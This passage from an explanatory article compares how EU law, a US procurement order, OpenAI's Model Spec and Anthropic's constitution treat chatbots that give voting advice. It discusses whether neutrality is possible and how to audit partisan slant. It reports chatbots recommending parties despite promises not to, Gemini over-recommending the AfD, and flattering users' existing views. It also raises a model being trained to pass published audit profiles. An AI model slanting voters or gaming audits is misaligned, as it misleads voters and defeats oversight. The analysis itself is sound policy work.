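The order covers only what the government buys, so it does not protect a voter who uses a personal ChatGPT account. Even for a federal agency, reviewing documents is a weak check on voting advice. A developer can truthfully report that it never intended to favour a party while its model recommends that party 50% more often than a published formula would. An agency could discover this only by testing the model on a large set of voter profiles itself.

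### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Company rules apply to far more conversations than the EU's ban does. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of an "agenda" of their own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. This rule is broader than the ban because it applies to how the model answers and requires no proof of harm.

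The word "agenda" does not clearly cover every kind of slant, though. The slant that the Princeton researchers found with memory switched on depends on emphasis, which the Model Spec covers, but it favours whichever party the user already supports, so it is hard to call it an agenda of ChatGPT's own. Atkinson and Saproza quote a narrower promise that OpenAI made before the 2024 US presidential election, that ChatGPT would not "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". They found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party when pressed.

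Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Under it, Claude should be even-handed, so that people across the political spectrum can see it as fair, and by default should keep its own opinions on divisive political issues to itself. This content test is close to Weber's rule for lecturers. The constitution adds a process test, that Claude should not influence people in ways that bypass their "rational agency". It also notes that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

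Anthropic has published a test of even-handedness that gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares the answers. The test would detect a chatbot that wrote three strong paragraphs for one party and a hesitant one for its rival, but not a preference like Gemini's, which shows up only when someone counts recommendations across many voters. Both companies write their own rules and can change them, and outsiders can usually test only the answers.

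The rules differ most clearly when they meet the same three answers. The table gives a plain reading of each, since courts and regulators have settled few of these questions:

| Rule | Names the "best" party, though the user stated no priorities | Names the closest party to a full profile | Secretly favours one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it distorts decisions and does significant harm |
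| EU high-risk entry | Allowed, with duties if the purpose is to influence votes | The same | The same, and the ban may also apply |
| US order (federal purchases) | Forbidden if the developer deliberately built in the preference | Allowed | Forbidden if deliberate |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Forbidden if it serves an agenda of the model's own | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's constitution | Against the default | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

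None of them clearly deals with an accidental preference, which is what most of the election tests have found.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Michel Schimpf, who helped build a German election chatbot called Wahl.Chat, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that "there is no such thing as non-biased information". For example, if the designers of the voting aid in the town election leave out the question about parks, the Homes Party gets −10, the Civic Party −16 and the Parks Party −20. The resident then gets different advice, even though the formula is public, the parties' positions are correct and the weights are her own.

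*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and the measure of distance can substantially change the recommendations of Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid. Candidates can also change how they report their positions.

Balance between parties raises the same difficulty, because equal space for every party helps small ones and space in proportion to votes helps large ones. Even a rule that demands neutrality has to define what counts as ideology. The American order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a "dogma", and many people would call that choice partisan.

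Refusing all voting advice, as the AP wants chatbots to do, is not neutral either. People who follow politics would lose little, but Atkinson and Saproza's results suggest that those with the least interest in politics and the least education would lose the most, at least on the three issues they studied. Chatbots could reduce that loss by referring people to a conventional voting aid, but only if people then used it.

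Yet some chatbot advice fails to be even-handed under any reasonable standard. When a voter's answers are identical to a party's, the total distance between them is zero however the voter weights the issues, and no other party can be closer. So if a chatbot almost never puts the CDA first for a voter who agrees with the CDA on everything, a different weighting of the issues cannot justify its advice. The chatbot must have the parties' positions wrong or be using a criterion the voter did not ask for.

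An auditor can also compare a chatbot with several imperfect standards at once. If Gemini had recommended each of the seven German parties equally often, the AfD would have received 14% of its recommendations. The AfD received 15% of the votes that people reported and about 20% of the formula's recommendations. None of these shares is uniquely neutral, but Gemini gave the AfD 29% of its recommendations, well above all three. Anyone who defends that figure should have to name the standard that justifies it.

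A chatbot could pass these checks by matching every party's perfect supporter correctly and still push voters with mixed views, who are the majority, in one direction. A company could also train its model to pass a published set of profiles, so auditors would need to write new ones for each election. The case for requiring such audits rests on how hard it is to explain a chatbot's bias once it is found. Critics of a conventional voting aid can point to a question they consider loaded and calculate its effect, while critics of a chatbot can currently do little more than count its recommendations and guess at the cause.

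A safer design would match voters to parties with a published formula and use AI only to explain the issues. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a chatbot that explains the statements in a Dutch voting aid, with answers written by researchers. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University found that participants without a degree were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot for this and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu thinks voters should ask chatbots for information about parties, not for recommendations.

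Someone would still need to check the explanations, since a chatbot can persuade people by choosing which true facts to mention. Someone would also have to choose the statements. For the town election, the council could give that job to a panel with a member from every party on the ballot, and publish the statements the panel rejected.
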